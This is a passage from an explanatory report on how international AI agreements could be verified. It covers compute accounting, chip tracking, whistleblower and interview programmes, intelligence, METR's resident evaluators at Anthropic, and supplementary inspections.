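Rounding causes more trouble, because computers round decimal numbers and adding them in a different order can change the result. Whole-number arithmetic mostly solves this, but the parties must agree on what happens when a number gets too large. If a system caps totals at 127, then (127 + 50) − 50 gives 77, while 127 + (50 − 50) gives 127. Letting totals wrap round, like the hours on a clock, gives the same answer in either order. Hardware errors are rare enough that repeating a suspicious calculation should be sufficient.

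The Prover must also keep users' prompts for these checks. Baker et al. estimate that storing the prompts adds about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing them, so privacy is a bigger concern than expense. The Verifier could address this by choosing a random sample from a list of hashes, without seeing the prompts, and having the Prover store only that sample.

Cryptography may eventually replace some of this re-running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. A provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. This would be strong evidence for 1.A but would not help with 2.A, since a provider could prove that every answer to its customers came from the committed model while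 training a forbidden model on other chips.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research needs some way of accounting for compute, even if the limit does not mention compute. For example, a company told to delay using a new model internally could still use it on chips that nobody was effectively monitoring.

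No simple measurement shows how many operations a chip has performed. Utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical peak that goes into useful work, ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent. The working paper describes three ways to deal with this problem.

| Option | What the Verifier measures | What counts as accounted for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hours for which chips were active | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation) | Estimating the best achievable utilisation |
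| B | Total operations, estimated from power use | Declared operations × an allowance for repeated ones | Power use also depends on temperature, chip design and the type of calculation |
| C | Active hours and the pattern of power use | Hours whose pattern fits the declared work | A Prover might imitate the pattern |

To see how Option A works, take again the cluster from Layer 1, whose 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a month. Each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the Verifier assumes 50 per cent utilisation. The Prover declares 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the Verifier confirms the figure by re-running samples. The hours accounted for are:

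1.2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) ≈ 6.67 million chip-hours

That is 93 per cent of the total. The missing 530,000 chip-hours equal about 740 chips doing undeclared work all month. But if the Prover's engineers had achieved 46.3 per cent utilisation instead of 50, the declared work would have filled all 7.2 million hours. Option A alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

If the Verifier's estimate of efficiency is too low, the Prover can hide work. A Prover that secretly achieves 55 per cent can declare enough work to fill the month at 50 per cent and still have the equivalent of about 900 chips free. The Verifier should therefore assume high efficiency, but then an honest Prover with less skilled engineers will appear to be cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such a Prover reach the assumed level, although this would mean transferring technology to a rival.

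Option B has to allow for repeated calculations. During training, chips often recompute a result because that is quicker than retrieving it from memory. If power readings imply 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations and the Prover declares 1.2 × 10²⁵, an allowance of 1.25 hardware operations for each declared one accounts for the difference. Without the allowance, a fifth of the work appears undeclared. The agreement could limit repetition, but this would make training somewhat less efficient. Option B suits inference better than training, because inference does not normally involve such repetition.

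Options A and B also need the re-running described above, because a Prover could hide undeclared work by exaggerating the amount of declared work. Accounting helps re-running by limiting the computing power available for forging records, so a serious error in either check would weaken the other.

Option C now has some experimental support. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used an external coil to record 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to permitted activity (idling and inference) and had it flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

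The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, although a single alarm is a poor basis for estimating a rate. The method also depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the Verifier is making that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training. The Verifier could reduce this risk by making the recording in a trusted cluster. The experiment separated training from other activity, which would suit a ban on training, but a rule that allowed some training runs and prohibited others would need much finer distinctions.

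### Why small percentages matter

A 5 per cent error on 10,000 chips is 500 chips, which is below the framework's threshold for large-scale use, but the same error on a million chips is 50,000, many times the threshold. More detailed measurements would reduce the error, but Baker et al. expect that a small margin of error may require a device for every chip, and therefore millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

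In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more familiar form of accounting, in which companies log every job in GPU-hours, publish a breakdown and have an outside auditor check it. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, or 60,000 chips in a million, even under significant adversarial pressure.

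As algorithms become more efficient, a fixed error can also hide more dangerous training each year. Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous model takes 50,000 chips for several months today and that the number of chips needed halves every year. A 5 per cent error on a million chips could hide one such project now and four in two years. If the Prover's stock of chips also doubled in that time, the same percentage error could hide eight. Baker and colleagues therefore think these layers probably suit the early years of an agreement best. The layers could remain useful for longer if societies became better at withstanding misuse, so that causing serious harm took more compute.

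### Hidden clusters and shared parts

One remedy for 2.B is to verify the chips' chain of custody, from the factory until their destruction, by checking the location and ownership of a random sample. Inspectors could use cameras and hard-to-fake identification numbers, and could exempt people who own only a few chips.

Sampling would require fairly few checks. If a Prover has diverted 5,000 chips out of a registered million, checking 460 at random gives about a 90 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. As with the chip lock, however, older chips and those from a secret factory may never be registered.

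The other remedy moves Layer 1's compliance lock from the chip to a tamper-proof server enclosure and relies on the off-chip methods to detect violations. Baker and colleagues assign one remedy to each layer but say the two could just as well be swapped.

The two layers still share some parts. Both test models on separate trusted chips to complete 1.B, so the second layer adds little there unless it uses different machines and different tests. Both may also send their records to the same trusted cluster, where one design flaw or corrupt operator could spoil the results of both. If someone defeats a tap or sensor, a server lock that relies on it may also fail. Chip tracking does not depend on any of this equipment, so the two layers are probably most independent for 2.B.

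### How close the technology is

Before states rely on these two layers, Baker and colleagues want substantial progress on analysing traffic, detecting forged records, predicting a given job's power use, and building the devices and enclosures. In early 2025 they found that most of the specific problems on their list were receiving little or no work. That has begun to change. At the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), held in May by the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed subjects including re-computation, analog sensors and zero-knowledge proofs.

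*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, is somewhat more optimistic. It rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, without speculative advances in technology. This rating rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training spread over many small data centres. Brundage co-wrote both reports and Harack gave feedback on the RAND one, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

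Some researchers now want to start by verifying only that chips are running permitted models, which could support a pause on all training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in this approach and thinks it is useful, but warns against focusing on it exclusively. Verifying training is arguably harder, but it would let states allow some training to continue. The 2026 results from Kimpson and Anthropic mostly help with inference-only verification.

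None of this technology is ready for use in a treaty. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that states agreeing to pause training today would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on means such as inspectors and satellites. Better technical tools would let them switch the data centres back on.

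## Layers 4 to 6: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, with inspections in support

States could set up Layers 4 to 6 without waiting for new hardware, because they rely mainly on information from people. Baker and colleagues assume that a large group struggles to keep a violation secret. Somebody may report it on purpose (Layer 4), give it away in an interview (Layer 5) or tell a foreign intelligence service about it (Layer 6). Intelligence services may also intercept messages or break into computers.

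The hardware layers need a different device or test for most subgoals. Here a single mechanism can serve all four, because every kind of large violation takes people to carry it out. The same office that hears about a falsified training record can hear about a secret data centre. The working paper lists the staff who would know about each kind of violation:

| Violation | People who would know |
|---|---|
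| False or non-compliant declaration (1.A, 1.B) | Researchers and engineers on the declared project; officials and managers who ordered or coordinated the violation; anyone who faked evidence for the hardware layers |
| Undeclared use of a known cluster (2.A) | Researchers and engineers on the secret project, or on a permitted project altered to hide it; officials and managers; anyone who defeated the hardware layers; staff who run or oversee the cluster |
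| Hidden cluster (2.B) | The same researchers, engineers, officials and managers; anyone who diverted chips or broke their locks; construction, maintenance and security staff; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; finance, procurement and legal staff |

A hidden cluster involves the widest range of people, many of them outside the AI company. This helps verifiers because chip locks and chip tracking miss old chips and chips made in a secret factory.

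### How a whistleblower programme would work

Ordinary regulators already rely on whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information leads to. It awarded about $600 million in 2023, which implies fines of at least $2 billion. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2016 case in which three whistleblowers revealed that Merrill Lynch was misusing up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. Merrill Lynch settled for $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

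An AI agreement must also handle the harder case of a Prover that is a government and wants to silence its own engineers. Encryption and anonymity tools such as Tor do not help someone whose screen is visible to a camera or whose computer contains a backdoor. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the Prover regularly send relevant employees to an office that the Verifier physically secures, perhaps close to where they work. Because the visits are routine, attending one does not mark an employee as a whistleblower. Every visit should also last the same amount of time so that the Prover cannot identify whistleblowers by how long they stay.

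An employee who knows of no violation may still know something that contradicts the declaration. At the office, the Verifier can ask employees to check what the Prover has declared about their own work. In a low-tech version, the Prover loads its training code and a record of how it divided its chips among projects onto a personal computer. The employee reads the relevant parts while a representative of each side supervises from where neither can see the screen or keyboard. The Verifier then takes a hash of the files to confirm that the Prover declared the same thing elsewhere. In the earlier example, an engineer who had spent the spring training a second model would see that the declaration left it out, and the Verifier would learn this without seeing any code.

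Some companies in the supply chain are too big to interview everyone. Amazon's cloud division and the chipmaker TSMC have around 100,000 employees each, so interviews would have to focus on the most relevant staff. The Prover might then leave out staff who might reveal violations, or send impostors. The Verifier can compare the list of interviewees with publications and social media, ask questions that someone in the role should be able to answer, and check whether the team is about the usual size. Any impostors would also know about the deception and could report it.

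The Prover and the Verifier would agree in advance on what employees may disclose and what the Verifier may ask. A whistleblower could describe a suspected violation and suggest where to look for evidence, but could hand over models, data or code only through a confidentiality-preserving system. Employees could also tell the Prover if the Verifier pressed them for trade secrets.

The parties could encourage reporting by offering money or asylum, training staff to recognise violations, and having political and industry leaders publicly call whistleblowing legitimate. Rewards might tempt people to invent accusations, so the Verifier should pay only after confirming an allegation independently.

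Some jurisdictions now give whistleblowers legal protection. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, bars frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report catastrophic risks, and requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for reports of AI Act breaches that November. Both depend on the government being on the whistleblower's side. An international programme also has to work when the government is the violator, which is why Baker and colleagues emphasise the secured office so strongly.

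### Interviews

Unlike a whistleblower, who decides to reveal a violation, an interviewee may reveal one by accident, for example by contradicting a colleague. Accomplices can agree on a story beforehand but may not tell it convincingly. Agreed limits on questions would protect the Prover's secrets.

A Prover may trust interviewers from a third party more than those from a rival government, but a new international body would take longer to set up and might be less effective. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries as interviewers.

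A reliable lie detector would make interviews much stronger. Baker and colleagues advise against developing one because of its potential for abuse, and they leave it off their list of research priorities. One likely abuse would directly damage Layer 4, since a Prover could use the detector to check whether each employee returning from the Verifier's office had reported anything.

### National intelligence

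Layer 6 can work without the Prover's cooperation. Baker and colleagues assign it to national agencies because states have spent decades building intelligence capabilities and international bodies have not. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than discovering them itself. States already spy on one another, but authorising an international agency to spy would also expose them to a new risk.

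Baker and colleagues suggest that a party without a capable intelligence service could rely on rivals to watch each other. If the United States and China were both parties, each would have its own reasons to look for the other's violations. This argument is stronger for detecting violations than for proving them, because an agency that finds one may not want to reveal how it knows, and other states may suspect that a rival's accusation is political. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that third parties would find intelligence harder to verify than evidence from the other layers.

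### Numbers and loyalty

States could probably get these three layers running soonest, since they are fairly cheap and do not necessarily need new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear. To show how many people work on frontier AI, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in three technical reports: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The developers defined "contributor" differently, and the lists probably omit many people who could report some violations, such as data-centre staff. The GPT-4 figure also excludes Microsoft, which supplied the computing infrastructure.

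The chance that someone reveals a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose each of them has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, independently of the others. With n people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 94 per cent for 287 people but only 18 per cent for 20. If careful vetting cut each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the figure for 287 people would fall to 25 per cent.

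A government could try to reduce the risk of exposure by choosing a small, loyal group and keeping it under surveillance. It could also divide up the work so that most contributors believed they were on a permitted project. Baker and colleagues concede that enough loyalty and compartmentalisation might defeat whistleblower programmes even with good incentives. Such a group would probably also conceal the violation in interviews, so Layers 4 and 5 may often fail together. Intelligence agencies have a better chance of finding evidence that does not depend on anyone's willingness to talk.

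These layers also make the hardware layers harder to defeat. To get past the on-chip checks, a state might need people to find a flaw in the chip, tamper with the hardware or slip an altered design into a factory. One interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. People with the skills to break the hardware are also fairly scarce. Interviewees estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and that Europe has at least 200. The Verifier might be able to identify most of the leading researchers and give them a chance to report.

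If developers learned to train frontier models across thousands of consumer devices, the hardware layers would lose much of their value because they focus on AI chips. Training this way would probably involve many accomplices, so the personnel layers could still detect it.

### What automation does to the premise

In 2025 Baker and colleagues warned that automation could reduce the number of people needed for AI development, and therefore the number who could reveal a violation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises evidence from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, on how far automation has gone at one company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed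 perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, also with considerable uncertainty. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but researchers told METR of "signs of life".

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

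METR measured speed, not the number of people a project needs. But a Prover could presumably use some of the same gain to keep the old pace with a smaller team, which the calculation above shows would make cheating much safer. The premise still holds for frontier development as companies practise it in 2026, but is probably weaker than when the working paper came out.

Baker and colleagues reply that some people would still be involved even if AI did all the engineering. Organisations would still have leaders, data centres would need people to build and maintain them, and humans might oversee deployment. This reply is most convincing for hidden clusters, which involve builders and suppliers. It is weaker for a false declaration or a secret training run in a known cluster, because most of the people who would know about either are the researchers and engineers whose work AI is taking over.

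They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to report violations and refuse to help with them. The Prover could remove this behaviour or never train it in, but somebody would have to do or order that, and could then become a whistleblower.

### Resident evaluators

METR's staff, working the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks gathering evidence inside Anthropic. They reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. On 15 October 2026, two weeks before they finished, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners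 whom regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the closest existing trial of outsiders questioning a frontier developer's staff about their work, and secrecy already conflicted with verification there. According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which would have been a small test of compute accounting.

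SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the company and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The point about authority matters most for a treaty, in which the Prover could not withdraw access without openly breaking the agreement. The arrangement shows that a developer can host outside examiners, but it provides little evidence about whether they would catch one determined to deceive them.

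### Inspections and other supplements

Inspectors work within several of the six layers, for instance by looking for signs of tampering or confirming where registered chips are, but inspections are not themselves a layer. Baker and colleagues class searches for undeclared clusters as a supplement. They count 15 supplements, although their text describes only 13. A method is a supplement if it cannot complete any subgoal or if a Prover could clearly evade it even when the Verifier uses it well. For the mechanisms in the six layers, they could at least outline a plausible defence against every trick they identified.

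| Supplement | What it could add | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of suspected sites | Find hidden clusters | Inspectors must know where to look |
| Satellite and aerial images, including infrared | Suggest sites to inspect | A Prover can disguise a data centre or split it into small ones |
| Cameras in data centres | Show whether anyone moves chips or tampers with equipment | They do not show what the chips compute |
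| Design checks during construction | Rule out hidden rooms | They cover only sites the Verifier knows about |
| Financial audits | Show whether spending adds up | The Prover can forge documents |
| News and social media | Reveal construction or the effects of a secret deployment | The effects may appear only after the harm |

The cameras and design checks come directly from IAEA practice. The agency's inspectors check its tamper-evident cameras on site, and it examines nuclear facilities during construction for hidden rooms and piping. It also uses satellite images to assess what states report and to plan inspections.

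The other supplements include information from data-centre suppliers and several extra technical tests. One is to check whether a declaration makes sense. For example, an AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations would deserve a closer look.

Even a weak verification method can help if avoiding it exposes a cheat to a stronger one. For example, a Prover might build a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites, but few companies have experience with this, and their employees could report the project.

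Wasil and colleagues give inspections a much larger role. Three of their ten main methods are inspections, covering data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Five more are "national technical means", which a state can use without the other side's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The last two are chip location tracking and automatic reporting by chips. Whistleblowers are an awkward fit for methods that need no permission because, as Wasil and colleagues note, a determined state could block contact with them. They credit Baker with suggesting regular in-person meetings, which the Prover would have to allow.

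The two papers disagree less than their lists suggest. Wasil and colleagues include methods that could detect some unauthorised training or data centres, and expect the methods to cover one another's gaps. Baker and colleagues want each layer to be able to establish compliance alone, and they also cover deployment. Wasil and colleagues recognise similar limits, noting that a Prover could bury a data centre and pump its heat into a large body of water, or move development to an organisation not registered as an AI developer. They also think inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorised training in a data centre, so such inspections would depend partly on Layer 1.

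Factory inspections look more useful than the working paper's ranking of inspections might suggest. Few plants can make advanced chips, and inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor space or its number of lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon). Those estimates would help with the chip locks and chip tracking, because both require the Verifier to know what the factories produce.

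### When the evidence is ambiguous

Much of the evidence from these methods will be inconclusive, such as a nervous interviewee or a power reading slightly different from what was expected. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier begin by asking for clarification. A permanent commission of experts from both sides could handle such questions, as similar commissions did in earlier arms control. In the compute accounting example, where 7 per cent of a cluster's time was unaccounted for, the Prover might show that its engineers had used the chips less efficiently than the Verifier assumed.

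If the explanation does not settle the matter, the Verifier can investigate the particular site, project or group of employees more intensively, for instance by interviewing more people or re-running more of the declared work. The IAEA similarly responds to some ambiguous findings by re-establishing a facility's whole inventory. Because this is slow and expensive, it also gives the Prover a reason to keep good records.

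The next step is to relax some of the secrecy restrictions. The parties could let the compliance tests output more than "pass" or "fail", or let more people read the declarations, starting with the Prover's relevant employees, who may already have access. The Verifier would read the code only as a later resort. The other parties could also impose a partial penalty, so that a Prover could not get away with a large violation by splitting it into several doubtful ones.

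In an extreme case, the Verifier could demand that the Prover switch off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those chips, at a high economic cost, but a hidden cluster could keep running.
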